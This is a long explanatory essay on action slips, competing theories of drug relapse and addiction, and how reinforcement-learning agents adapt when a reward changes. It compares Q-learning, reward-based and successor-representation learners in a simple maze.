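Slips like this tend to happen in familiar places, during routine tasks, when the person is thinking about something else. JoHo's *What are the nature and varieties of human error?*, a study guide to Reason's work, retells one of Reason's own slips. He was making tea at home when his cat began to miaow for food, and he spooned the cat food into the teapot. Both tasks were routine and involved filling an open container, and the cat had interrupted him.

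### Competing routines

Suppose someone takes sugar and cream in coffee but only sugar in tea. They nearly always make coffee, but today they are making tea. Once they have stirred in the sugar, the cup, spoon and cream jug look much as they do when they make coffee, so they might pour in cream out of habit.

In *Attention to Action*, Norman and Shallice (1980) explain such slips as the result of competition among schemas, the routines they assume the brain stores for actions such as pouring cream. A larger schema, such as the one for making tea, activates the smaller ones it needs. A schema's activation also rises when the surroundings match its usual triggers, and falls when an incompatible schema is active. Once its activation passes a threshold, the schema takes control, normally until it has finished.

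Most routine action needs nothing more. For new or dangerous tasks, or when a person has to resist a habit, a supervisory system adds activation to the schema the person wants or takes some away from its rivals. It cannot choose the action directly, so a habit with strong enough triggers can override the person's intention even while they are paying attention.

This example uses invented numbers to illustrate how a slip could happen. Suppose the sight of the sugared cup gives "pour cream" an activation of 6 and "drink" an activation of 4. Attention adds 3 to "drink", making it 7. Each schema's activation then falls by half of its rival's, and the threshold is 3.

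| | Pour cream | Drink |
|---|---|---|
| With attention | 6 − 3.5 = 2.5 | 7 − 3 = 4 |
| During a lapse of attention | 6 − 2 = 4 | 4 − 3 = 1 |

If the person is paying attention, only "drink" passes the threshold, but if their mind wanders at that moment, only "pour cream" does. A lapse while they were stirring would have done no harm, because stirring belongs to both routines.

Norman and Shallice designed the theory partly to explain everyday experiences like these, so the fact that it explains slips is not strong evidence for it. Patients with damage to the frontal lobes provide better support. In a card-sorting test, they tend to keep using an old rule even when the experimenter tells them they are wrong, yet they are also unusually easy to distract. Losing the supervisory system would produce both problems, even though they seem opposite. Without it, a patient could not override a schema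 that was much stronger than the others, or stick with one that was only slightly stronger.

### A network that loses its place

In 2004 the psychologists Matthew Botvinick and David Plaut described a neural network that learned to make coffee and tea without separate schemas or a supervisor. At each step, the network receives information about what it is looking at and holding, and produces the next action. It also receives its own previous internal state. In simplified form, the state changes like this:

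h ← f(Wx + Uh)

Here x is the current input and h is the internal state, a list of numbers. W and U are connection strengths that the network learns, and f keeps each number within limits. Because each state depends on the one before, h carries a trace of the earlier steps. After the sugar goes in, x is the same for tea and coffee, so the network can determine whether cream comes next only from this trace.

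Botvinick and Plaut produced slips by adding random noise to the network's internal state, h. A little noise in the middle of a step usually does no harm, because the input leaves only one likely action, as when a full spoon is held over a cup. At a point where tea-making and coffee-making diverge, the noise can make the state for tea resemble the state for coffee. The network then pours cream into the tea as smoothly as if it had been making coffee. More practice at coffee makes this error more likely, because more of the noisy states then lead to adding cream.

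Losing track in this way would also explain a slip from Reason's collection, in which someone began pouring a second kettle of water into a pot of freshly made tea, with no memory of having just made it.

The two theories differ on what happens to the intention. According to Norman and Shallice, the plan to make tea can survive but fail to influence the next step. The network stores no plan apart from its record of progress, so when that record degrades, the network is in nearly the same state as if its task had been to make coffee.

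### Slips under time pressure

Psychologists have tried to induce slips with the slips-of-action test. People first learn which key to press for each picture and what outcome the press earns. The experimenters then tell them that they will now lose points for some of the outcomes, and show the pictures in quick succession. Pressing a key that leads to one of those outcomes counts as a slip. The patients with OCD who kept responding for worthless outcomes were taking a test of this kind. Their weaker knowledge of the outcomes could also explain their responses, so the test cannot isolate habit.

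Hardwick and colleagues (2019), in *Time-dependent competition between goal-directed and habitual response preparation*, changed the correct response instead of the outcome's value. Twenty-two people learned which of four keys to press for each of four unfamiliar letters, and practised for 4,000 trials over four days. The experimenters then swapped the keys for two of the letters. Participants showed no sign of a habit when they could take their time. They learned the new arrangement in about 44 trials, compared with about 40 in a condition with different letters where they had barely practised the original arrangement.

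Next, the participants heard four evenly spaced tones and had to press a key exactly on the fourth. The letter appeared at some point in the 1.2 seconds before that tone, which let the experimenters control how long people had to prepare.

When people had less than about 0.3 seconds to respond, they could only guess. With 0.3 to 0.6 seconds, those who had practised for four days often pressed the old key. During the first 0.3 seconds in which an accurate response was possible, they did this 25 percentage points more often than after minimal practice. Over the next 0.3 seconds, the difference was 7 points. A few of these errors remained even when people had 0.9 to 1.2 seconds, so time pressure greatly increased the slips but was not necessary for them to occur.

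Hardwick and colleagues explain this as a race. The letter automatically makes the person prepare the old response, and the correct response replaces it a little later. The old response appears only if the person has to move in between:

Chance of a slip = chance that the old response is ready × chance that the new one is not

Suppose that after 0.45 seconds the old response is ready on 80 per cent of trials and the new one on 30 per cent. The chance of a slip is then 0.8 × 0.7, or 56 per cent. If the new response is ready on 98 per cent of trials by 0.9 seconds, the chance falls to about 2 per cent. (These figures are illustrative, and ignore guesses.)

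Another 14 people practised for 20 days. When they had very little time to respond, they pressed the old key a further 10 points more often than the four-day group, but not when they had longer. They did not take significantly longer than that group to prepare the correct response. Hardwick and colleagues conclude that the extra practice had made the old response ready sooner, without making it harder to replace.

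This could explain why de Wit and colleagues found no habits after long practice. Their participants could often succeed by withholding a response, so a habit might have prepared a response they never made. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues cite a later experiment that supports the idea of hidden habits. People with long practice gave the correct new responses, but more slowly than people with little practice.

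Several laboratories have repeated the main result. Rafei, Suddell and colleagues (2026), in *Does time pressure reveal habits?*, tested whether it extends to devaluation. Two groups trained for six days on the same game, choosing whether to phone or cycle to each of four organisations. Each organisation led to a picture of faces or landscapes. The experimenters then reversed the correct response to two organisations for one group (n = 28). They told the other group (n = 29) that one kind of picture was no longer worth having and not to respond for it.

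With 0.2 to 0.5 seconds to prepare, the reversal group was right on 89 per cent of unchanged trials but only 64 per cent of reversed ones. More time removed most of the difference. In the devaluation group, people held back on about 83 per cent of trials with the unwanted picture even with the least time, and extra time did not improve this. Rafei and colleagues also scored both groups from 0, for perfect performance, to 1, for responding as if nothing had changed. Between the shortest and longest preparation times, the average score fell from about 0.50 to 0.10 in the reversal group, but only from 0.38 to 0.32 in the devaluation group.

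Time pressure therefore does not reveal habits equally well in every test. Rafei and colleagues suggest that some people kept responding because they did not know, or had not accepted, which picture was now worthless. Knowledge of the outcomes had dropped from 93 to 79 per cent over training, and people who knew less tended to slip more, though this link was weak. The reversal result also has two limitations that Hardwick's experiment did not. There were only two possible responses, so some apparent slips were probably random errors, and no group had minimal practice for comparison.

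### Is there a reason behind a slip?

People often catch a slip while making it. One of Norman's informants stopped just before pouring tea into an open tin of tomatoes that stood beside the cup. Norman argues that catching an act in progress requires comparing it with what one meant to do. If so, the intention must still exist while the hand does something else. In other slips the intention is lost, at least for the moment, as with the person staring into the fridge.

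People also disown their slips, but they regret giving in to temptation too, so disowning an action does not by itself show that it involved no desire. How easily they can stop is better evidence. A driver who notices a missed turning can turn round, whereas someone tempted by a cake may know what they are doing and still have to resist.

By this standard, Guthrie's cigarette is a doubtful example, because a smoker may well want to smoke. Norman and Shallice describe a similar case in which one of them had decided against another bite of a very rich dessert, then ate it during a brief lapse of attention. They also discuss someone who went to get the car out and stopped to put on gardening boots, and suggest that this person may have secretly wished to avoid work. In their theory, actions compete for control, and such a wish could help the habitual action win when habit alone would not have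 been enough.

But a slip can happen without a wish like this. Another person, who had recently been playing cards, was counting pages at a copying machine and went from "ten" to "Jack, Queen, King". It is hard to see what desire that could have served. Hardwick's participants also had no evident reason to prefer the old key, and a hidden preference for it would not explain why a few tenths of a second made so much difference.

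A slip might still be done for a reason, even without a rival desire. Wood, Mazar and Neal (2021) argue that it need not be, because a familiar context can trigger a habit without activating any goal. Rafei and colleagues cite an opposing account by Buabang and colleagues, in which slips are goal-directed but rely on outdated knowledge of what each response achieves. On this view, someone who presses the old key is trying to respond correctly but briefly follows the old rule. Norman's collection includes slips that fit this account well. For example, one person reached up to take off glasses they were not wearing, an action that would have made sense if they had been wearing them.

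The timing of the errors cannot settle the dispute, since an old rule might come to mind faster than a new one. The page-counter is harder for the goal-directed account to explain, because nobody believes that the eleventh page is a jack. The driver is difficult too, because the driver often wants to go home, but going home is not a way to get fish. Explaining the slip by a brief belief that this was an ordinary journey home would require some independent sign of that belief. Otherwise, the only evidence for the belief is the slip it is supposed to explain.

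Neither account requires a desire that competes with the person's intention. If Wood and colleagues are right, the letter prompts the old key press without any goal. If Buabang and colleagues are right, the person presses the old key in an attempt to press the correct one.

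## People who take a drug after deciding to stop

A driver who forgets to stop for fish can correct the mistake once they notice it, but someone who has given up heroin and is on the way to buy some usually already knows they are going against their decision. *Cue-Elicited Brain Activity and Treatment Outcomes in Substance Use Disorders* reports relapse rates of 40 to 60 per cent after treatment, and many of the people who relapse sincerely meant to stop.

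Theories of addiction differ on why people take a drug after deciding to stop. The cause might be an urge that has grown out of proportion to the pleasure the drug gives, a need for relief, a habit, or a stored estimate of the drug's value that is too high. Or perhaps the person changes their mind about stopping.

### An urge that outgrows pleasure

In 1993, Robinson and Berridge based their incentive-sensitization theory on three findings: repeated doses of an addictive drug can sensitize the dopamine systems, the change persists long after the last dose, and dopamine produces "wanting" but not liking.

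Researchers first saw sensitization in the way animals move. *The psychology and neurobiology of addiction* (Robinson and Berridge, 2000) describes rats with dopamine damage on one side of the brain, which makes them turn in circles on amphetamine. The rats received the same dose every three or four days, and they turned more and more over ten sessions. Widely spaced doses sensitize animals most, though some animals hardly sensitize at all. Those that do can stay sensitized for months or years.

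If all three findings hold, a vulnerable person's "wanting" should grow with use and stay high after they quit, while their liking stays level or falls. Cues such as the people and equipment connected with the drug should intensify the urge, and the urge should outlast withdrawal, which would explain relapse after months of abstinence.

The theory covers only some drug users. Robinson and Berridge note that 25 to 40 per cent of people who try heroin become addicted, and accept that many others take drugs for pleasure, company or relief and can stop when they choose.

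The weakest part of the original argument was its step from rats moving more to humans craving drugs, since moving more is not the same as "wanting" more. Later experiments found that sensitized animals also pursue rewards harder. For humans, Robinson and Berridge cite a ten-year study in which drinkers who developed an alcohol disorder reported wanting alcohol more over time, while their liking for it stayed high and stable. The theory predicts this pattern, although someone who reports wanting a drink may be reporting an ordinary desire as well as an urge.

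### Craving, and cocaine that felt like placebo

Robinson and Berridge also cite a meta-analysis of craving and drug cues that found each one-unit increase in these measures was associated with more than double the odds of later drug use or relapse. *How Long Does Craving Predict Use of Methamphetamine?* describes one study in which craving predicted a return to drinking within six months, and another in which it did not predict drug or alcohol use two years after treatment. An urge that rises and falls with cues might well predict drug use next week better than drug use next year. But craving could also predict use because people who already intend to use a drug start to look forward to it.

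Some people take a drug without reporting any craving or pleasure. In an experiment by Marian Fischman, cocaine users could press one of two buttons for an infusion. On some days one button gave salt water and the other gave a dose of cocaine too low to produce any feeling or detectable change in the heart and circulation. The users said that both buttons gave placebo and that they had sampled them equally, but they had pressed the cocaine button more. In a similar study, opioid users worked for a dose of morphine that they called placebo, but did not work for real placebo.

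Other drug studies also show that the high and the drug-taking can vary separately. Robinson and Berridge's 2000 review describes cocaine users who received pergolide, which stimulates dopamine receptors. The users rated cocaine's high as weaker and their wish for cocaine as stronger, and they took as much as before.

The button experiment is good evidence that people can pursue a drug without noticing pleasure or desire, but weaker evidence for "wanting". If a tiny dose of cocaine releases a little dopamine, and dopamine updates cached values, the cocaine button would gain a higher cached value than the other button, and the users could have chosen it for that reason. They also hadn't decided to avoid cocaine that day, so there was no decision for an urge to overcome.

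### Looking for the extra dopamine

The theory predicts that addicted people's dopamine systems overreact to drugs and their cues. To test this, researchers inject a radioactive tracer that attaches to dopamine receptors and use a PET scanner to measure how much of it binds. Dopamine competes with the tracer for the receptors, so less of the tracer binds when dopamine rises.

*Kappa-Opioid Receptor Signaling in the Striatum as a Potential Modulator* reports that a stimulant lowers tracer binding by 15 to 20 per cent in healthy people, but that four studies found a smaller drop in people dependent on cocaine. Taken at face value, the smaller drop means that their dopamine systems had become less reactive.

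*The influence of conditioned stimuli on [11C]-(+)-PHNO PET binding in tobacco smokers* summarises studies in which cues for cocaine or amphetamine raised dopamine in both dependent and non-dependent people. But *Presentation of Smoking-Associated Cues Does Not Elicit Dopamine Release* reports that smoking cues did not release dopamine in smokers who had gone an hour without a cigarette.

Robinson and Berridge think the setting explains much of the conflict. Flight attendants who smoke typically feel little craving during a long flight, when they cannot smoke, and begin to crave a cigarette as the plane nears its destination. A scanner may suppress a sensitized response in the same way, because people don't take cocaine there. Robinson and Berridge cite a study in which cocaine users prepared the drug with their usual equipment and showed a sensitized dopamine response. In another study,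 users without the equipment did not show this response.

This explanation is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test, since someone can always blame a negative result on the laboratory. Scanning the same people with and without their usual equipment would be a fairer test.

### Does the theory cover heroin?

Most of the original evidence came from studies of amphetamine and cocaine. Critics doubt that opioids work the same way and point to a study in which people addicted to heroin felt euphoric after a 50-milligram injection of it, but scans showed no rise in dopamine. Other critics note that both people and rats prefer to take heroin at home and cocaine elsewhere, which suggests that the two drugs are rewarding for different reasons.

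Robinson and Berridge (2026), in *Can the incentive-sensitization theory of addiction incorporate addiction to opioid drugs?*, reply that the people in the heroin study had used the drug for about ten years and had taken methadone, a replacement opioid, the day before. In animals, tolerance hides sensitization for days or weeks after heavy use. In people who had used opioids without becoming dependent, morphine did lower tracer binding, by 8 or 9 per cent. Dopamine must rise roughly fivefold to lower binding by 10 per cent, so even this small drop suggests a large rise in dopamine.

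A high without dopamine is less damaging to the theory than it looks, because the theory denies that dopamine causes pleasure. But it leaves the urge for heroin without a source. Evidence from rats suggests that opioids can sensitize dopamine release. Rats that received morphine for ten days released more dopamine than untreated rats when they got a small dose 3 days later, and again at 30 days. In people, brain scans show that pictures of drugs activate heroin users' nucleus accumbens more than pictures of tasty food do, while the reverse is true of people who don't use heroin. It is reasonable to extend the theory from rats to people who use opioids, but the scans measure blood flow, not dopamine, and Robinson and Berridge know of no study that has tested the central question of whether opioids sensitize dopamine release in people.

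One testable prediction is that drug cues should release more dopamine in persistently addicted people than in casual users who can quit when they wish.

### Parkinson's patients who begin to gamble

Researchers can't ethically give people a drug to see whether they become addicted to it, but the treatment of Parkinson's disease comes close to that experiment. The disease destroys dopamine neurons, so doctors prescribe levodopa, which the brain turns into dopamine, or dopamine agonists, which act on dopamine receptors directly. Patients without medication are less likely than other people to have addictions, but on medication some begin to gamble, shop, binge on food or seek sex compulsively.

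*Parkinson's disease under dopamine replacement therapy as a human framework* (Fleury, Pirondini and colleagues, 2026) gives these rates from a survey of 3,090 patients.

| Medication | Patients with a compulsion of this kind |
|---|---|
| Levodopa without an agonist | 7.2% |
| Agonist without levodopa | 14% |
| Both | 17.7% |

Other estimates reach 45 per cent, partly because researchers disagree about what to count. Including excessive hobbies, for example, raises the figure to between 30 and 40 per cent. The survey also covered patients at a single point in time, and their doctors had chosen the drugs, so patients on agonists may have differed from the others in ways that affected the results. For example, doctors tend to prescribe agonists to younger patients.

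Changing the dose gives better evidence that the drug is responsible. In 2008 Mamikonyan and colleagues followed up 15 patients who had developed compulsive gambling, buying or sexual behaviour on an agonist. The twelve who had stopped the agonist or cut it sharply all reported improvement, and ten of them no longer met the criteria for a disorder. Their doctors had mostly raised their levodopa to compensate, so the total amount of dopamine medication had hardly changed, which suggests that the agonist in particular was responsible. The study had few patients and no comparison group, so some of the improvement could have had other causes.

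A further 3 to 5 per cent of patients take far more of their medication than their doctor prescribed, and some visit several neurologists to get it. Robinson and Berridge report that these patients do not necessarily like the medication more than other patients do. In scans, those who released more dopamine after taking levodopa also reported more compulsive wanting for the drug, but how much they liked it was unrelated to the dopamine release. Their craving can intensify just after a dose, when withdrawal should be weakest.

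A study that followed patients over time fits the theory less well. It found that those whose mood rose and fell with their medication were more likely to develop compulsions. Euphoria on the medication was more closely linked to these than low mood as the medication wore off, and Fleury and colleagues suggest that this pleasure may lead to the compulsions. Patients who feel euphoric don't necessarily enjoy gambling more, but their euphoria makes them a less clear example of an urge without pleasure.

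Fleury and colleagues also warn against treating these patients as a model of all addiction. The patients are older than most people who become addicted, their disease damages other chemical systems besides dopamine, and they got the drug from a doctor without having to seek it out. Learned cues probably matter less to them than to someone who has bought heroin on the same street for years. The evidence for extra dopamine release is strongest in patients who overuse their medication and weaker in those who gamble or shop compulsively. Agonists can cause compulsions without Parkinson's disease, since they also do so in people with restless legs, whose brains are not degenerating. They do so less often in that group, so the disease seems to add to the risk. Temperament seems to add to it too, since patients who developed compulsions had been keener on novelty beforehand.

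### Relief from withdrawal

For most of the twentieth century, the usual explanation of addiction was that people start taking a drug for pleasure and continue to avoid withdrawal. In 1974 the psychologists Richard Solomon and John Corbit developed this idea into opponent-process theory. According to the theory, a drug produces a pleasant state, and the body counters it with an unpleasant one. With repetition the unpleasant reaction grows stronger and lasts longer, so the drug feels less good and its absence feels worse. The neuroscientist George Koob later linked the unpleasant reaction to CRF, the stress-related messenger from the shock-rod experiments.

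The theory describes many people and helps explain which treatments work. Redish (2021), in *Addiction from a Computational Perspective*, notes that methadone for heroin and patches for nicotine have been very successful, while addiction to stimulants has been much harder to treat with drugs. Replacement should help most when people are mainly trying to escape withdrawal, and withdrawal from cocaine, a stimulant, is fairly mild. Redish also cites evidence that the emotional crash after a dose drives further drug-taking.

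Avoiding withdrawal doesn't fully explain why people take a drug after deciding to stop. Cocaine is highly addictive even though it doesn't cause strong physical withdrawal, and nobody compulsively takes the antidepressants that do cause withdrawal. Rats that have stopped pressing a lever for heroin start again more readily after a small dose of heroin than after a drug that brings on withdrawal signs. People also relapse after withdrawal has ended.

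A defender of the theory can answer that distress outlasts the physical symptoms of withdrawal, and Koob's later versions do include lasting low mood. This answer fits heroin and alcohol better than cocaine. In one study that Robinson and Berridge cite, cocaine users showed no prolonged mood disturbance during 28 days of abstinence. CRF is also an ambiguous sign of distress, because food releases it too, and rats will seek out stimulation of CRF neurons in some of the same regions. Withdrawal may contribute to relapse by making drug cues more compelling, as hunger does with food cues. Relapse during withdrawal would then involve both a wish for relief and a stronger urge to take the drug.

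### Habits that resist punishment

The neuroscientists Barry Everitt and Trevor Robbins proposed that drug-taking begins as a goal-directed action, becomes a habit, and in some people becomes a compulsion. In their account, control moves from the ventral to the dorsal striatum over the same period. Redish cites supporting evidence from devaluation experiments, in which cocaine, amphetamine and alcohol all made animals more likely to keep responding for an outcome that had lost its value.

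Ordinary habit does not explain why someone would keep taking a drug despite great harm, so the theory also needs evidence that long drug use makes animals keep seeking the drug when they are threatened with punishment. Louk Vanderschuren and Everitt provided some in 2004. They trained rats to work for cocaine and separately taught them that a signal meant a shock to the feet. When the signal came on, rats with a short history of taking cocaine stopped seeking it, but rats with a long history carried on. Rats with an equally long history of working for sugar still stopped, so practice alone did not cause the persistence. The long-term cocaine users had learned to fear the signal normally. Other experimenters found that a small proportion of rats would cross an electrified area to reach cocaine.

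These experiments show persistence despite harm, but they don't show that it is habitual. A rat might cross the shock because it wants cocaine very much. Fleury and colleagues note growing evidence that compulsion can come from excessive goal-directed behaviour. Devaluing cocaine itself gives mixed results. When experimenters made rats ill after cocaine and returned them a month later to the place where they had taken it, the rats pressed the lever as much as those whose cocaine had kept its value, which suggests habit. Once a cue for cocaine appeared, the same rats pressed less, which suggests goal-directed behaviour.

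The proposed shift within the striatum is also uncertain. In *Cocaine Cue-Induced Dopamine Release in Recreational Cocaine Users* (2017), Cox, Yau and colleagues showed non-addicted cocaine users cues matched to their own use and found dopamine release in the dorsal striatum. If that response appears before addiction, it cannot by itself mark the change from use to compulsion.

Everitt has described addictive habits as having a "Must Do!" quality that other habits lack. Robinson and Berridge object that this quality itself needs explaining, and that if it is a strong motivation, then the motivation, not the habit, causes the drug-taking. Robbins has suggested that it may be a rationalisation people offer afterwards for an unmotivated act, like the tics of Tourette's syndrome. In a later version of the theory, leaving the habitual act undone is itself distressing, and the person takes the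 drug to end that distress. This is an alternative to explaining the act by an urge for the drug, and it predicts that going through the motions without the drug should bring some relief.

Habit theory explains the last few steps of taking a drug, such as lighting a cigarette, more convincingly than the hours before, when an addicted person may have to raise money, find a new dealer and negotiate a price. Redish points out that somebody who robs a shop to buy drugs is not carrying out a well-practised routine.

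### An error that learning cannot cancel

David Redish, a neuroscientist, offered a different explanation in 2004, in *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry*. Normally a cached value stops rising once it matches the reward, because the prediction error has fallen to zero. But if dopamine carries the prediction error, and a drug releases dopamine chemically, the brain will register a positive error however well it has predicted the drug. Redish wrote the error as

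δ = max(γᵈ(r + V′) − V + D, D)

and updated the value in the usual way:

V ← V + αδ

Here r is the drug's ordinary reward, d is the delay before it arrives, and D is the extra dopamine that the drug releases. Taking the max, the larger of the two quantities, keeps the error from ever falling below D, so V rises a little with every dose. Without the max, D would just act as a slightly larger reward, and V would settle at a slightly higher level.

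In Redish's simulations, the drug had an ordinary reward of 1 and a D of only 0.025. If the learning rate is 0.1, there is no delay and nothing follows the drug, the drug's value grows as shown below, compared with the value of food with a reward of 1.

| Times received | Stored value of drug | Stored value of food |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| 36 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| 236 | 1.50 | 1.00 |
| 436 | 2.00 | 1.00 |

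For the first few dozen doses, the drug looks like any other reward. After that, its value rises by 0.0025 with each dose, and even without sensitization, the learner will prefer it by the 436th dose to food worth nearly twice as much.

The simulated user still responds to price and alternatives, but less and less. As the price rose, choices of the drug fell about half as steeply as choices of an ordinary reward. Redish suggests that this is why paying people to stay off cocaine works for some but not for everyone. He predicts that it should work best early in an addiction. He does not believe that values in a real brain grow without limit. When he let each dose weaken dopamine's effect by 1 per cent, the values stayed finite and the simulated user behaved much the same.

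Some of the model's predictions failed. It implies that further use should always raise a drug's value. In an experiment Redish described in 2021, rats learned to press two levers for the same dose of cocaine. The experimenters then removed one lever and reduced the dose from the other. The remaining lever should have gained value with every dose, but the rats' behaviour did not fit that prediction.

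The model also makes a prediction about blocking, in which an animal that has learned that a light predicts food learns little about a tone later added to the light, because the food is no surprise. If a drug always produces a prediction error, an animal given the drug instead of food should learn about the tone as well. The first test, with cocaine, found ordinary blocking. Jaffe and colleagues (2014) then examined individual rats in *The Absence of blocking in nicotine high-responders as a possible factor*. Most rats showed blocking with nicotine, but those that responded most strongly to nicotine showed it only with food. Redish takes this as a sign that the model describes the minority of animals that become addicted. This is a fair reading, since only a minority of people become addicted, but he proposed it after the first test had failed.

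The model also predicted that a trained animal would release dopamine twice, first in response to the cue and then in response to the drug. Experimenters have since found both bursts, though in different parts of the nucleus accumbens.

Gambling is harder for the model to explain, because a win delivers no drug. *Disordered gambling* points out that the model implies only drugs can be addictive. The evidence from the Parkinson's patients does not solve this problem, because an agonist stimulates dopamine receptors fairly steadily through the day, whereas the model requires a pulse of dopamine at each win.

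Redish regards the drug's stored value as the same thing as its incentive salience, but the two theories differ on timing. A stored value has to rise dose by dose, while the κ formula allows a cue's pull to jump as soon as the state of the brain changes, as it did in the sensitized rats given a new dose of amphetamine. The κ formula better fits cases where stress suddenly strengthens an old cue's pull. Both theories fit a preference for the drug that grows gradually over hundreds of doses.

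Redish later argued that addiction is a symptom with many possible causes, including inflated values, premature habits and false beliefs, such as a teenager's belief that smoking looks cool. On that view, two people who take the same drug may relapse for different reasons.

### Choosing the drug when distressed

The psychologist Lee Hogarth argues that addicted people take drugs mostly because they expect the drugs to help. In experiments, smokers chose tobacco less often after it was made less attractive, for example with health warnings, even when they received no tobacco during the test. More dependent smokers chose tobacco more often overall, but they adjusted to its lower value as much as the others did, which a strong habit would have prevented.

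Hogarth then tested the effect of mood by having young drinkers choose repeatedly between looking at pictures of alcohol and pictures of food. Sad statements and music made them choose alcohol more often, especially those who had said they drank to cope. On this account, distress raises the drug's expected value, and the person chooses it because of that value. Unlike the older withdrawal theory, this account allows the distress to come from causes other than the drug, such as debt, loneliness or depression, all of which can outlast withdrawal by years.

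The experiments measure small choices in a laboratory, and picking a picture of beer doesn't break a promise to stay sober. They also don't rule out an urge as the cause of those choices. Incentive-sensitization theory also holds that distress makes cues more compelling, so a sad person might choose alcohol because they expect relief or because its picture has become more attractive. Asking people what they expect would help only partly, since they don't report their urges reliably, as the experiment with cocaine users and two buttons showed. The theory that people take drugs for expected relief has most trouble explaining relapse when things are going well. Robinson and Berridge cite reports of relapse after a promotion or a lottery win.

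### Is any of this compulsion?

The psychologist Gene Heyman and the philosopher Hanna Pickard argue that addicted people choose to take drugs. Heyman relies on large American surveys in which most people who had ever been dependent on an illegal drug were no longer dependent, usually without treatment. Robinson and Berridge agree that many people who misuse drugs in their twenties stop on their own by their thirties or forties.

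Drug users also respond to incentives. People who can choose between cocaine and money take less cocaine as the amount of money rises. Rats will press a lever more times for a dose of cocaine than for a sip of saccharin, yet most choose saccharin when offered both. The minority that choose cocaine are the same rats that will endure a shock to get it. Getting drugs also takes planning. Pickard adds that people often have good reasons to use drugs, such as relieving misery when they have few other ways to do so, and may not fully accept how much harm the drugs are doing.

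Ordinary choice can even explain why someone decides to stop and then does not. People and animals value a reward less the longer they must wait for it, and the loss is steepest over short delays. Redish gives a common formula:

Present value = r / (1 + kd)

Here r is the size of the reward, d is the delay and k measures the person's impatience. Suppose a cigarette is worth 4, the benefit of not smoking it is worth 10 but arrives three days later, and k is 1 per day. Five days beforehand, the cigarette is worth 4/6, or 0.67, and abstaining is worth 10/9, or 1.11, so the person decides not to smoke. When the cigarette is in their hand, it is worth 4 and abstaining is worth 10/4, or 2.5. They smoke because they now prefer to, just as they earlier preferred not to, and once the cigarette is finished they can sincerely resolve not to smoke the next one.

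Robinson and Berridge accept most of these facts. They agree that addicted people are not helpless in the way Aristotle described, like someone carried off by the wind. They propose a weaker sense of compulsion, motivational compulsion, in which an urge can be extreme even if people can resist it at times. They compare it to starvation. Starving people dream about food and can hardly think about anything else, but they can still plan how to get it, and might hold back for a while if somebody threatened them. So planning and sensitivity to incentives do not show that an urge is ordinary.

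They also stress how often a person has to resist. Someone who resists 99 in every 100 urges has only a 13 per cent chance of resisting 200 in a row, if each is independent of the last. An observer who saw any one of those urges would correctly conclude that the person could resist it.

Holton and Berridge (2014) take a similar middle position in *Addiction Between Choice and Compulsion*. They argue that people cannot directly control their dopamine systems but may still be able to control what those systems lead them to do, just as we cannot choose how things look to us but can decide how to act on what we see.

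Part of this dispute is over the word "compulsion". The rest is over whether some addicted people face urges much stronger than ordinary temptation. The surveys do not settle that, because the people who quit may have had weaker urges. But Robinson and Berridge cannot simply assume that they did. If stopping is the only sign that someone was never sensitized, nobody who stops could count as evidence against the theory. Their proposed comparison of persistent and casual users would supply an independent sign. Until someone carries it out, the Parkinson's patients are the best evidence that a change in dopamine can create urges well outside a person's normal range, since their gambling began after they were prescribed a drug and mostly ended when they stopped taking it.

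### What the person acts against

Someone who relapses may take the drug despite judging that it is not worth taking, planning to stay off it, or expecting little pleasure from it. The theories differ about which of these the person has to be acting against.

| Theory | Why the person takes the drug | What they act against |
|---|---|---|
| Incentive sensitization | A cue triggers an urge | Possibly all three: judgement, plan and expected pleasure |
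| Relief from withdrawal | They expect to feel less bad | The plan, and perhaps a judgement about the long run |
| Habit | The situation triggers the act | The plan, and the judgement if they still hold it |
| Redish's model | The drug has an inflated stored value | Any judgement or expected pleasure that has stayed accurate |
| Choice under distress | The drug now seems the best option | An earlier plan at most |

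Redish's original model contains only one kind of value, so the simulated user has no separate judgement to act against. Keramati and Gutkin (2012), in *Drug-dominated dopamine circuits spiral addicts down to a cognitive/behavioral conflict*, add such a judgement by giving their learner several levels, from abstract decisions down to detailed habits. The drug inflates values most at the lower levels, so the learner can place a low value on drug-taking as a course of action and still favour each movement that leads to it.

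If Hogarth or Heyman is right about a particular relapse, the person need not be acting against anything they want or believe at that moment. They made a plan while calm, then abandoned it once they felt worse. If Robinson and Berridge are right, the person could truthfully say, while reaching for the drug, that it isn't worth it and that they won't enjoy it. What people say at that moment is imperfect evidence, though. Robinson and Berridge think a strong urge distorts choice, so even on their account the person might sincerely say they had changed their mind.

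## Reinforcement learners whose goal has changed

Like Redish's simulated drug user, a purely model-free learner has no separate judgement to act against. Suppose a programmer trains one to fetch red blocks, then starts rewarding it for blue ones. It will keep fetching red blocks for a while because its cached values are still higher for them. Those values now differ from the new reward and from what the programmer wants, but both are outside the learner, so its failure to adapt is not a conflict with itself. An agent can act against its own evaluation only if it has at least two evaluations of the same options and follows one while the other ranks a different option higher.

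### One maze, four learners

Learners differ in which changes they can adapt to. For example, a simulated agent might face a fork where the left corridor leads to food, worth 10 to the agent, and the right corridor leads to water, worth 4. After some practice, it always turns left. The experimenter then makes one of three changes: removing the agent's need for food, removing the food, or adding a wall that diverts the left corridor into an empty room, leaving the food in place but out of reach.

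After the change, the experimenter places the agent inside the left corridor until its values there are correct, then returns it to the fork. The agent has learned what the corridor now leads to, but has not entered it from the fork since the change. The learning rate is 0.1, later rewards count in full, and the agent always takes the action with the higher value.

Q-learning, a standard model-free method, stores one number for each action in each place. The value of walking down the left corridor is now 0, but the value of turning left at the fork is still 10, and it falls only when the agent turns left. As with the two levers, the agent needs nine trips to bring that value below 4, whichever change the experimenter made.

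*Reward Bases* keeps a separate cached value for each kind of reward and adds them up according to present need:

V = m(food) · V(food) + m(water) · V(water)

For turning left, V(food) is 10 and V(water) is 0. If the need for food, m(food), drops from 1 to 0, the total drops to 0 and the agent turns right immediately, without having to revisit the corridor. But if the food disappears while the agent is still hungry, V(food) drops only through experience, which again takes nine trips.

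The successor representation separates where an action leads from what each place is worth:

V = M · w

M lists how often the agent expects to visit each place after an action, and w lists the reward in each place. For turning left, M has a 1 for the food's location and a 0 for the water's, so the value is 1 × 10 + 0 × 4 = 10. Once the agent finds that the food is worthless or missing, the food's entry in w becomes 0, and so does the value of turning left. The agent adjusts more slowly to the new wall, because the wall changes the route and leaves w as it was. At the fork, M still predicts a visit to the food, and each trip reduces that prediction by only a tenth.

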